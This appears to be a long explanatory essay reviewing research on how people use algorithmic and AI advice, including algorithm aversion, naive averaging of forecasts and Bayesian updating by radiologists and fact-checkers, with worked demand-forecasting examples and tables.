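Letting staff make small changes to a good model's output looks like an easy and effective way to get them to use it, but it is a much weaker form of oversight. If a grocer let managers change each order by up to 2 percent, they might accept the system more readily. But if somebody typed an extra zero into the stock record and the system ordered no tins, the managers couldn't correct the order, because 2 percent of zero is zero. Participants also worked from the same facts as the model. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that larger changes may improve accuracy where people know something important that the algorithm doesn't.

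People might want this control only because they can't see how the model works. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. The model added up a separate contribution from each factor, so graphs could show exactly how it reached a prediction. Half of the participants saw these graphs. Some participants could not change the model's predictions, some could change them by up to 50 bicycles, and some could change them freely. Only the first two groups had to decide whether to use the model.

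Of the people who could change the prediction by up to 50, 73.9 percent chose the model, compared with 51.1 percent of those who couldn't change it. The graphs made little difference: 63.9 percent of people who saw them chose the model, compared with 60.2 percent of those who didn't. But only 180 people faced this choice, so the result is compatible with the graphs having any effect from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18. Participants also saw the graphs before they knew that they would have to choose, and Bohlen and colleagues didn't check whether participants had studied them. The experiment suggests that showing people a model's general logic once is a less dependable way to win acceptance than letting them change the result, but it doesn't show that explanations are ineffective.

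### The same advice under two labels

People who bet on their own forecasts over a model's may not distrust algorithms in particular, because people also give too little weight to advice from other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, therefore compared how people reacted to the same advice from an algorithm and from human advisers.

In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could revise their guess, with a chance of a $10 bonus if the final answer was accurate. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the estimate from earlier participants' guesses, and others that it was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm just took an average, and the estimate was only one pound off. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their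 first guess to the estimate under the algorithm label, and 30% under the human label. People also relied more on advice labeled as an algorithm's when they forecast the ranking of pop songs and when they predicted how attractive one person would find another. Logg and colleagues asked researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected participants to rely more on the human advice.

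These results conflict less with the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues than they appear to, because the people who guessed the weight never saw the algorithm make an error. In the 2015 experiments, people who hadn't seen the model err also tended to favour it. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, and they give as an example the paper by Petropoulos and colleagues on planners' big losses.

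The experiments also asked for different kinds of answer. Take a person who moves 45 percent of the way towards an algorithm and 30 percent of the way towards another person. In the experiments on labels, this counts as appreciation. But she has kept 55 percent of the weight for her own estimate, so if she had to choose between the algorithm and herself, she might well choose herself. If the algorithm had the better record, that choice would count as aversion. (How much weight she ought to give it is a separate question.)

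Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for an algorithm's estimate weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's, and when they had forecasting experience. National security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than the general public did, which made their estimates less accurate. Demand planners probably have more in common with these professionals than with online volunteers, so the main results may overstate how readily planners would accept a forecast. But only about 70 professionals took part, and they worked in a very different field.

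### Which tasks people hand over

Whether people prefer an algorithm's advice also depends on the task. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. They argue that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

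Where both conditions held, responses favoured AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Elsewhere, they favoured humans by an average of 0.50. The standard deviation measures how widely responses vary from person to person. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI will be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 58 percent of the time in the first case and about 36 percent in the second.

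Results vary widely around these averages. In the supplementary tables of *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, about 80 percent of new results for tasks that meet both conditions should fall between −0.14 and 0.67, with outliers removed, so some studies of such tasks should still find a preference for humans. The theory is also partly circular, because believing that AI is better at a task is already close to preferring to use it. The other condition, the need for personal treatment, is more informative because it means people may refuse a system they consider more capable. Qin and colleagues also sorted tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, but this didn't predict when people would prefer AI.

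Sales forecasting should be a task where people readily accept an algorithm's advice. A forecast for tinned tomatoes doesn't have to account for anyone's unique circumstances, and the software can handle far more data than a planner can. Planners still change many of these forecasts, so a general preference for humans over machines is probably not the main reason. The meta-analysis is a limited guide to what planners do, because it includes studies of hotel robots, automated job interviews and restaurant service, and combines what people said with what they did. It found that people favoured algorithms more strongly in their attitudes than in their behaviour.

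Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) reported in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* that people's stated preferences can be a poor guide to how they use advice. A firm that surveys its planners about their trust in the forecasting software may therefore learn little about how often they will override its forecasts, or by how much.

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, cite that result as one reason to doubt that people reject algorithms by default. They also criticise earlier experiments for giving participants less information about the algorithm's expertise or accuracy than about the human's, which made the human look like the safer choice. In their three experiments, 841 people compared algorithms and humans as decision-makers in financial and romantic matters. Participants' preferences depended on how good the outcome would be and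 how much say they would keep, though the strength of these effects differed between financial and romantic decisions. The experiments found little sign that people rejected algorithms simply for being algorithms. This fits the experiments on adjustable models, where people rejected the model much less often once they kept some control.

### Cadets, the public and wrong advice

A person who rarely accepts a machine's advice will avoid many of its errors but miss much of its help, so it is useful to measure in one experiment how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) did this, comparing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

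Participants had a few seconds to compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide and decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the recommendations were sometimes wrong. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

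In those easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues call this automation bias, which is following a machine's output, or failing to act because there is none, despite available evidence that the machine is wrong. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, whether AI or human, had been extensively tested. This information had little effect on the public. The cadets seem to have paid more attention to evidence of reliability than to whether the adviser was a machine.

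The results for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted a trial as aversion if the AI's advice was correct and the participant didn't switch to it. They report aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. These percentages are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was wrong. If the advice was correct in about half of them, participants kept their first answer in about 90 percent of the trials where it was correct. Many had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI, but their figure seems to also include people who agreed with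 the AI.

The difference between the cadets and the public in following wrong advice is better supported. It remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for participants' age, sex, accuracy in practice rounds, background in AI and trust in AI. They suggest that military training may partly explain it, but the experiment can't confirm this. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and people who choose a military academy may differ from their peers before training begins.

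### What "aversion" explains

In the 2015 experiments, rejecting the model's forecasts was a mistake. Participants had no private information, the model was more accurate, and most people who saw how both the model and the human performed had evidence of this. Outside the laboratory, a person can reasonably reject an algorithm's advice if they have information the algorithm doesn't use or have seen it fail on similar cases.

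In a hypothetical store, local events affect tomato sales in 5 weeks out of 50. The software has no data on these events. The table shows the average error, in tins, under three arrangements.

| Who makes the forecast | 45 ordinary weeks | 5 event weeks | All 50 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the software | 8 | 40 | 11.2 |
| Always the planner | 12 | 20 | 12.8 |
| The planner in event weeks only | 8 | 20 | 9.2 |

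If the planner had to choose one forecaster for the whole year, as participants did, she should choose the software. But she does even better if she rejects its forecasts in the five event weeks. Someone who knew only the yearly averages might call these rejections algorithm aversion, even though a firm would want her to make them.

In the same example, she should conclude little from one bad forecast in an ordinary week, since every forecaster has bad weeks. Several large misses in event weeks are a good reason to stop relying on the software in those weeks, but not to abandon it in the other 45. Participants in the 2015 experiments couldn't make this kind of exception, because they had to accept or reject the model for all ten students, even if they had noticed that it did badly on a certain kind of student.

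"Aversion" describes a choice that can have many causes, including unrealistic expectations of the algorithm, overconfidence in one's own judgment, a wish for control and a preference for methods that have some chance of being nearly perfect. These causes need different remedies. Showing a planner her own forecasting record might help if she overrates herself, but not if she only wants some control over the forecast.

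Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms and found an average effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. One method they consider promising is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. This may well increase acceptance, but it doesn't help a reviewer tell a good forecast from a bad one, so it could also lead reviewers to accept more of the algorithm's errors.

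It is more useful to judge oversight by whether people reject the algorithm's worse forecasts and keep its better ones. The planners Fildes and colleagues studied at manufacturing companies did this only partly, since most of the forecasts they left alone were fairly accurate but some were very wrong.

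## How people average their own number with the machine's

To keep an algorithm's good forecasts and correct its bad ones, a planner has to rely on it more in some cases than in others. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) argue in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend not to do this. They average their own forecast with the algorithm's and give the algorithm much the same weight each time, whether or not they know something useful that it doesn't use. The paper's term for this habit is naive advice weighting, and its model of the habit fits on one line:

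final forecast = w × algorithm's forecast + (1 − w) × own forecast

Here w is the weight on advice. A naive weigher uses the same w in every case, and that w can have any value. A planner who always uses 0.2 would look sceptical and one who always uses 0.9 would look enthusiastic, but both are naive weighers.

### Two products and one weight

The 2022 draft of the paper describes a forecasting task in which demand for a product depends on two factors:

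demand = 131 + 1.6 × public + 0.75 × private + noise

The noise is random variation that nobody can predict. The person knows both factors, while the algorithm has only the public one but uses it perfectly, so its forecast is 131 + 1.6 × public. If the public factor is 50, the algorithm forecasts 131 + 80 = 211.

Suppose the private factor for this product is 4. It adds only 3 units to the algorithm's forecast of 211, so expected demand is 214. A planner who first guessed 234 and then gives the two numbers equal weight will answer 222.5, which is 8.5 units too high. She should have left the algorithm's forecast alone, because it was only 3 units too low.

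For a second product, the public factor is again 50 but the private factor is 100, which adds 75 units and brings expected demand to 286. The planner first guesses 266, averages that with the algorithm's 211, and answers 238.5. Because she followed the algorithm too closely this time, her answer is 47.5 units too low, whereas her first guess was only 20 too low.

Her first guess was 20 units off for both products, so her judgment was no better for the second product than for the first. The difference lies in how much the algorithm was missing. Call her own mistake e (+20 for the first product and −20 for the second) and the effect of the private factor c (3 and 75). The error in her final answer is then

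(1 − w) × e − w × c

With a w of 0.5, this comes to 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 for the first product and −10 − 37.5 = −47.5 for the second. Averaging removes half of her mistake and half of her private information. This is a very bad trade for the second product but a good one for the first, because there she has almost no private information to lose. Adopting the algorithm's forecast outright would be even better for the first product.

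The best weight for a planner to give an algorithm therefore varies from case to case. If her guesses are typically 20 units off, and too high as often as too low, the weight that minimises her average squared error is 20² / (20² + c²). This is 0.98 for the first product and 0.07 for the second. A planner who used these two weights would have an average weight of about 0.52, almost the same as one who used 0.5 for both. The two planners would look nearly identical in experiments that report only the average weight people give to advice, or how that average changes when the adviser is an algorithm.

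Making people trust the algorithm more doesn't solve the problem either. If the naive weigher raised her w from 0.5 to 0.7, her error on the first product would fall from 8.5 to 3.9 units, but her error on the second would rise from 47.5 to 58.5.

### An answer that no average can reach

Changing the weight from product to product would help a lot, but it would still leave the planner well short of the best forecast for the second product. Expected demand is 286, and no average of the algorithm's 211 and her own 266 can be higher than 266. To reach 286, she would have to go above her own number, even further from the algorithm's.

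When the private factor raises demand, the best answer lies outside the two estimates whenever the planner's own guess is too low. If her guesses are too low as often as they are too high, this happens for half of the products whose demand the factor raises.

It helps to ask where her 20-unit mistake came from. Suppose she judged the private factor correctly, at 75 units, but thought that the rest of demand would be 191 units when it was really 211. That gives her first guess of 266. The algorithm had the 211 exactly right. By averaging, she mixes her wrong figure for the public part with the algorithm's correct one, and also throws away half of the 75 units that only she knew about. If she had started from 211 and added 75, she would have had the right answer. The same method works for the first product, where 211 + 3 = 214. (*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a proof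 that asking people for the correction alone leads to more accurate predictions when their estimates contain random error.)

Weight on advice is a misleading measure of the better method, which is to start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it for what it leaves out. Suppose a planner first guesses 266, sees the forecast of 211, and adds 75 to it for what it leaves out, answering 286. She has accepted the forecast in full, but her weight on advice is (286 − 266) / (211 − 266) = −0.36, which looks like a rejection.

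The table compares several methods on the two products. The last two columns give the average error when the second kind of product makes up half or a tenth of the planner's work. The "rough correction" row is for a planner who adds a correction to the algorithm's forecast but misjudges the effect of the private factor by a third.

| Method | Error, private factor 4 | Error, private factor 100 | Average, half and half | Average, one in ten |
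| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm alone | 3 | 75 | 39 | 10.2 |
| Planner alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Equal average every time | 8.5 | 47.5 | 28 | 12.4 |
| Whichever of the two is closer | 3 | 20 | 11.5 | 4.7 |
| Algorithm plus rough correction | 1 | 25 | 13 | 3.4 |

Equal averaging does worse than the planner alone when the two kinds of product are equally common, and worse than the algorithm alone when the second kind is rare. It does better than both only when the second kind makes up about 17 to 29 percent of the total. Even in that range, a planner who knew which source to use for which product would do better. The rough correction also does well, although a planner who misjudges the private factor by a third does not know it well.

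### What happened when people tried it

In the first experiment, online participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's prediction for each. Depending on the condition, their private information was valuable for every product, for none, or for only some. In the first two cases, a person can use one weight for all the products, so naive weighting does little harm. It does more harm when a person sees both kinds of product in the same session. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that errors were 20 to 61 percent higher when the cases were mixed.

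Another possible cause of the increase in error is that participants in the mixed condition tried to vary their weights but did it badly, because two kinds of product are harder to learn about than one. The paper's claim is also more modest than the formula suggests. It describes a bias towards a constant weight, which is consistent with people adjusting their weights, but not enough.

People may also average because they don't know what the algorithm has already taken into account. Suppose the planner knows the private factor is worth 75 units but doesn't know whether the algorithm used it. If it did, she should accept 211. If it didn't, she should answer 286. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the midpoint of 248.5 is a sensible compromise, and it isn't far from the 238.5 she would get by averaging the algorithm's number with her own. On this account, she adds only part of the 75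 units because she doesn't know whether the algorithm has already included them.

The second experiment tested a remedy for this, which Balakrishnan and colleagues call feature transparency. Participants learned which variables the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and their prediction error fell by 25 percent. According to the 2022 draft, a description of the algorithm's training data did not significantly help. A likely reason is that people use such a description to judge how far to trust the algorithm in general, which might make them raise or lower the weight they usually give it, whereas they can use a list of variables to identify which cases need a correction.

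A 25 percent cut in error would undo an increase of about a third, so feature transparency might offset the damage at the lower end of the 20 to 61 percent range, but not at the upper end. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, but it suggests that not knowing the algorithm's inputs explains part of the problem and that some of the averaging persists after people know them. Not knowing the inputs also can't explain all of the error in the example. For the product with a private factor of 4, it hardly matters whether the algorithm used that factor, and the planner still went wrong by holding on to her own poor reading of the public factor.

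The published version adds a third experiment, in which the researchers tried to get people to stop averaging and instead adjust the algorithm's forecast based only on their private information. Error fell by 34 percent.

Two other experiments on transparency tested whether people would accept an algorithm, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues measured how accurate people's forecasts were once they had one. In the bicycle-rental experiment by Bohlen and colleagues, graphs of how a model worked made little difference to whether people chose it. Dargnies and colleagues (2024) found much the same in a hiring experiment with 744 workers and 754 managers, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises a collection of papers in the journal *Management Science*. These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Balakrishnan and colleagues,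 because knowing an algorithm's inputs could make a planner rely on it more for some products and less for others, with no change in how often she uses it overall.

Telling people the inputs is also much easier than explaining the model. Morrisons' ordering software, for example, uses weather forecasts and public holidays. A store manager who knew this would have no reason to raise an order just because a bank holiday was coming, but would still have a reason to raise it for a street fair. The firm could list these inputs on the approval screen even if nobody there could explain how the software turns the weather into an order.

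### Planners who know their products

In the experiments, a person's private information was one extra number, and its effect on demand followed a fixed formula. A planner's private information is more likely to be a phone call from a customer or a memory of last year's fair. She may judge its effect better than a stranger would, because she has seen similar events. But she may also have strong habits, as the managers in Franses and Legerstee's research seem to have had. Knowing a product well could therefore reduce naive weighting or make it worse.

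Some evidence from other settings suggests that people vary how much they rely on an algorithm. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper about college advisers who work with an algorithm's predictions, cites a study by Snyder and colleagues, which found that people relied on algorithms when the algorithms did better than people on average and when people had to decide quickly. This is compatible with naive weighting, since a person can choose a weight that suits the general situation and then apply it to every case.

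A field experiment with drivers on a ride-sharing platform is harder to reconcile with a constant weight. Liu and colleagues (2023), whose work the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also covers, found that drivers were less likely to follow a recommended location when it clashed with their own experience of that place at that time of day, or with what other drivers were doing. The drivers therefore distinguished between recommendations, but not necessarily well. The platform presumably had records of their earlier trips, and if so, much of their experience wasn't private information.

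The model also assumes that the person has a number of her own to average, but a planner who sees the system's forecast first may never form one. If she sees 211 and adds 40 for a promotion, she hasn't averaged anything, even if 251 is halfway between 211 and the number she would have guessed unaided. Company records can't show whether a planner reached 251 by adjusting or by averaging. The difference matters because a planner who added 40 needs a better estimate of the promotion's effect, which wouldn't fix the problem for someone who should stop averaging.

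### What planners are rewarded for

Planners often care about more than an accurate forecast. At the British retailer whose forecasts Fildes and colleagues studied, planners raised some of their numbers to avoid running out of stock. A planner who enters 300 for the second product, where expected demand is 286, may have overestimated the private factor or added a safety margin. Neither a list of inputs nor a better weight would change her mind about the margin.

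Rewarding people for accuracy can make them rely more on an algorithm. Greiner and colleagues (2025) asked participants to estimate Airbnb prices under several pay schemes, some of them with help from an algorithm. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that both pay for performance and a tournament increased people's effort and their reliance on the algorithm's advice, without reducing their performance. Describing the algorithm as incorporating human expertise also made people use its advice more, especially those on fixed pay. These findings might help a firm whose planners ignore a good system. But relying more on the algorithm means a higher w, which increases the error for the planner with a private factor of 100. Pay for accuracy would fix naive weighting only if it also led planners to identify the cases that need correcting.

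### Algorithms that misuse their own data

In the demand task, the algorithm uses the public factor perfectly, so the planner can safely accept 211 and think only about the private factor. Commercial software is rarely so good. At the manufacturers that Fildes and colleagues studied, its forecasts were sometimes less accurate than simply repeating last month's sales.

Suppose the algorithm underestimates the effect of the public factor, using 1.2 where it should use 1.6. With a public factor of 50, it now forecasts 191. For the product with a private factor of 4, expected demand is still 214, so a planner who adds only her private correction and answers 194 is 20 units too low. The naive weigher averages 191 with her own guess of 234 and answers 212.5, which is only 1.5 units too low. Her guess is too high and the algorithm's forecast is too low, so the errors largely cancel. If she had also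 guessed too low, averaging would not have helped much.

Averaging is therefore reasonable when both estimates contain errors in interpreting the same data and neither draws on much private information. This may be why Petropoulos and colleagues got a good result when they averaged the planner's forecast with the software's after a big loss. A firm can check which situation it is in by using its records to test how well its software uses its inputs. If the software regularly underestimates the effect of price cuts, the best remedy is to fix the software. Until then, telling planners to adjust only for information the software lacks will leave that error in the forecasts.

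Planners can also misjudge a correction even when they know exactly which inputs the software lacks. A model that learns from past sales will usually include the average effect of a missing factor in its forecasts. If the private factor averaged 40 in the past and was unrelated to the public one, the model's constant would be 161, which is the original 131 plus 0.75 × 40 = 30 units. With a public factor of 50, it would forecast 241. A planner who saw a private factor of 100 and added the full 75 units would forecast 316, although expected demand is still 286. The right correction is only 45 units, for the 60 points by which the factor exceeds its average. Similarly, if there is a fair near the store every June, the software's ordinary June forecast may already include part of the extra sales. Information about the training data would be useful here, although it did not significantly help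 the participants in the experiment.

A list of inputs may even make one kind of error harder to catch. With the extra zero in the tomato stock record, for example, a manager who knows that the software uses that record might leave the proposal alone because it already accounts for stock. To catch the error, she would have to notice that the proposal makes no sense given the half-empty shelf. Loan evaluators in a field experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) seem to have used clues of this kind. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that evaluators and algorithms together did better than either alone in all four arrangements tested, and that the benefit was significantly larger when evaluators overrode flawed recommendations after spotting inconsistencies in them.

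## Why people react too little or too much to a machine's probability

Averaging a system's probability with a person's own estimate can give the wrong answer even when both are sound. Suppose the software puts the chance of a late delivery at 80 percent, and a planner has separate evidence that would justify 70 percent by itself. The right answer is about 90 percent, higher than either figure, because two independent reasons to expect a late delivery are stronger than one. A planner who averages the two figures and answers 75 percent is too cautious.

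### The right answer in odds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to apply in odds. Suppose half of this supplier's deliveries are late, so the starting odds are even. A probability of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, and 70 percent means odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the planner can multiply the odds:

4/1 × 7/3 = 28/3, or a probability of 28/31, about 90 percent

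Say the software uses shipping records and the planner's evidence is that the supplier sounded worried on the phone. The two are independent if, among late deliveries, worried calls are equally common whatever the software's figure is, and the same holds among punctual ones. (When the starting odds are not even, both figures already include them, so the planner has to divide the product by the starting odds to avoid counting them twice.)

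Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which makes it possible to give each source a weight:

log-odds of final belief = m × log-odds of machine's figure + s × log-odds of own evidence

If the evidence is independent and the starting odds are even, m and s should both be 1. These weights differ from weight on advice, where a weight of 1 means adopting the machine's figure outright.

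The planner can make three errors. If she gives the machine too little weight (m = 0.5), its odds shrink from 4 to 2 and she answers 82 percent. If she gives her own evidence too much weight (s = 2), she answers 96 percent. The third error, correlation neglect, is treating the machine's output as fresh evidence when it rests partly on what she already knows. Suppose the supplier was worried about a delay that already appears in the shipping records, and the software has properly accounted for it. Then the phone call adds nothing, and the right answer is 80 percent rather than 90.

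The table shows the planner's answer when her evidence agrees with the software's 80 percent and when it points the other way.

| How the planner combines the two | Own evidence 70% | Own evidence 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly, if the evidence is independent | 90 | 63 |
| Half weight on the machine | 82 | 46 |
| Double weight on her own evidence | 96 | 42 |
| Correctly, if the software already uses her evidence | 80 | 80 |

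In the last column, a planner who under-weights the machine and one who over-trusts herself both end up below 50 percent, so both prepare for a punctual delivery when a late one is more likely. With these weights they would make the same yes-or-no choice in every case, because only the ratio of m to s determines which side of 50 percent they land on, and that ratio is 1 to 2 for both. A firm that records only whether its planners accepted the software's warning can't tell the two errors apart.

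The difference between the two planners appears when they work alone. If the evidence justifies 70 percent, the planner who over-trusts herself will answer 84 percent, while the other will answer 70 percent. Comparing many of the first planner's answers with what happened will show that she is too sure. The two also need different help, since evidence of the software's accuracy won't do much for the first planner, who already rates the software correctly.

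### Radiologists and the AI's reading

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured these errors among experts in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by asking 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. They independently varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

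Most of the radiologists saw different patients under each combination. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings, and 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The repeat readings let the researchers compare what a radiologist believed about the same patient with and without the AI's figure. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

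By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to them, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI put the chance of disease close to zero and worsened when it gave a probability in the middle of the range, and these effects cancelled out. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent.

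Correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own evidence when the two overlap, can explain why AI advice makes a radiologist's decisions worse, because it can move her in the wrong direction. Giving the advice too little weight can't explain this. If the advice is good, she still moves in the right direction, only not far enough, so any resulting change in her decision is an improvement.

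Suppose 20 percent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray and estimates a 50 percent chance of the condition, while an AI estimates 40 percent. If the AI's estimate already reflects everything she has seen, she should lower hers to 40 percent. But if she treats it as separate evidence, she will raise her estimate above 50 percent, because 40 percent is twice the usual rate and seems to be another sign of disease.

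Agarwal and colleagues fitted several versions of economist David Grether's log-odds formula to the repeat readings. In the version that fitted best, radiologists treated the AI's figure as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The weights were 0.26 on the AI's figure and 0.88 on their own reading, which would move the radiologist in the example up from 50 to about 56 percent. The actual radiologists also raised their probabilities on average when they saw an AI figure between 20 and 60 percent, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

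Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's figure was close to zero, and those were the cases where it helped. So a reluctance to rule out disease, perhaps for fear of being sued, doesn't seem to explain the low weight they gave the AI. Open distrust doesn't seem to be the reason either, since only 16 percent said in a closing survey that they thought the AI inaccurate. The weights describe a typical radiologist, but individuals differed a lot, and 48 percent became more accurate with the AI. The researchers chose their method of comparing the models after registering their plan for the experiment, which makes the exact weights less certain than the lack of an average improvement.

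### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

An experiment on amateurs led to a different explanation. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65 percent of the statements were true. In the first of two rounds, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements. For each statement, they saw an AI's probability that it was true, could search the web, gave their own probability, and then learned the right answer.

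The experiment took place in 2024 and used GPT-4o, then a leading model, without internet access. The researchers adjusted its raw probabilities so that, for example, about 80 percent of the statements given an 80 percent probability of being true were true. They explained this to participants and tested their understanding. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20 that rose with the accuracy of their own probabilities.

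Participants judged 73.5 percent of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3 percent they would have got by always following the AI. But they did much better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI gave a probability of 50 percent, which was no help, they were right 62 percent of the time. When it gave a probability below 33 or above 69 percent, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. In those cases they under-responded, meaning they moved their beliefs less than the AI's output warranted.

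This result alone could mean either that participants under-weighted the AI or that they over-trusted their own evidence. The probabilities they gave suggest that they over-trusted their own evidence. 29 percent of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16 percent of those they called definitely true were false.

In the second round, participants judged some of the statements without the AI, which made it possible to separate the errors. Agarwal and colleagues used these judgments to work out how strong people's own evidence was. If statements that people rated at 90 percent were true only 75 percent of the time, the evidence behind those ratings supported a probability of 75 percent. For statements with the same AI figure, the researchers then ranked the answers people gave with the AI and the strength of the evidence people had without it, each from lowest to highest,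 and matched the two by rank. This showed what probability a person with evidence of a given strength would report after seeing a given AI figure.

People gave far too much weight to their own evidence and only slightly too little to the AI's figure. The researchers estimated that accuracy would rise by 1.7 percentage points if people weighted their own evidence correctly, and by 0.1 points if they weighted the AI's figure correctly. Correcting every error in updating would raise it by 2.2 points.

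This method assumes that all participants combined evidence by the same rule. It must also adjust for people putting in less effort when they saw the AI's figure, using the time they took and whether they searched. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. Still, over-trust was by far the larger error, and people called many wrong answers certain, which supports the same conclusion without these assumptions.

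### Why the two experiments disagree

Agarwal and colleagues fitted the simple log-odds formula to the fact-checkers and found a weight of 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on the fact-checkers' own evidence. The table applies both sets of weights to the late delivery, assuming even starting odds and a machine probability of 80 percent.

| Weights | Own evidence 70% | Own evidence 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, if the evidence is independent | 90 | 63 |
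| Radiologists' (0.26 and 0.88) | 75 | 40 |
| Fact-checkers' (0.8 and 1.6) | 92 | 44 |

A planner who weights the sources as the radiologists did is underconfident when the sources agree, while one who weights them as the fact-checkers did is slightly overconfident. When the sources disagree, both planners wrongly reject the machine's warning.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is plausible, but neither experiment tests it, because the two differed in much more than the participants' expertise. The fact-checkers learned the right answer after every statement, so they could see how reliable the AI was. The radiologists studied the AI's output on 50 example patients and read about its past performance before they started, which may be a less convincing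 way to learn how reliable it was. There is also some evidence that professionals differ in how well they know their own abilities. The radiology paper cites a 2026 analysis by Martin, which found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the AI.

Another possible cause is how the researchers measured a person's own evidence. In the radiology experiment, they used the probability the radiologist gave without the AI. By that measure, a radiologist who said 90 percent when her evidence justified only 75 would count as weighting her evidence correctly if she stuck to 90, whereas in the fact-checking experiment she would count as overconfident. This probably isn't the main explanation, because Agarwal and colleagues report that their results held when they first corrected the radiologists' probabilities for such errors.

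The two groups also differed in how much evidence they shared with their AI. The radiologists and their AI looked at the same X-ray, whereas the fact-checkers could search the web and their AI could not. The fact-checkers' unaided answers were only weakly correlated with the AI's figures (0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones), so treating the two as independent was nearly correct. A radiologist who sensed that the AI was partly repeating her own reading might have given it less weight in every case. That would be a crude correction for the overlap, but it would look like under-weighting in the estimates. This may explain some of the gap between 0.26 and 0.8, though the experiments can't show how much.

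### When the person and the machine share evidence

The harm from correlation neglect depends on how much evidence the two sources share. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of this, which splits the effect of AI help into two parts:

improvement from AI help = value of the new information − cost of misusing it

The value of the new information is how much a person would improve by using the AI's figure perfectly, given what they already know. The shortfall is how far their actual result falls below that. Separating the effect of AI help into these two parts is exact for squared error and some other common measures of error. AI help makes a person less accurate whenever the shortfall is larger than the value.

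In the main version of the model, the person and the machine each estimate an unknown number, such as next week's demand, by averaging a set of equally informative cues. The overlap is the share of the machine's cues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each estimate is but doesn't realise that some cues are shared, and so counts those cues twice.

In this example, a planner has 8 cues and background knowledge worth another 8. She already has two-thirds of the machine's cues. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for three machines, scaled so that the planner's average squared error when she works alone is 100.

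| Machine's cues | Of these, shared | Planner uses the machine perfectly | Planner counts shared cues twice | Machine alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 98 | 102 | 145 |
| 6 | 4 | 94 | 99 | 114 |
| 9 | 6 | 89 | 95 | 94 |

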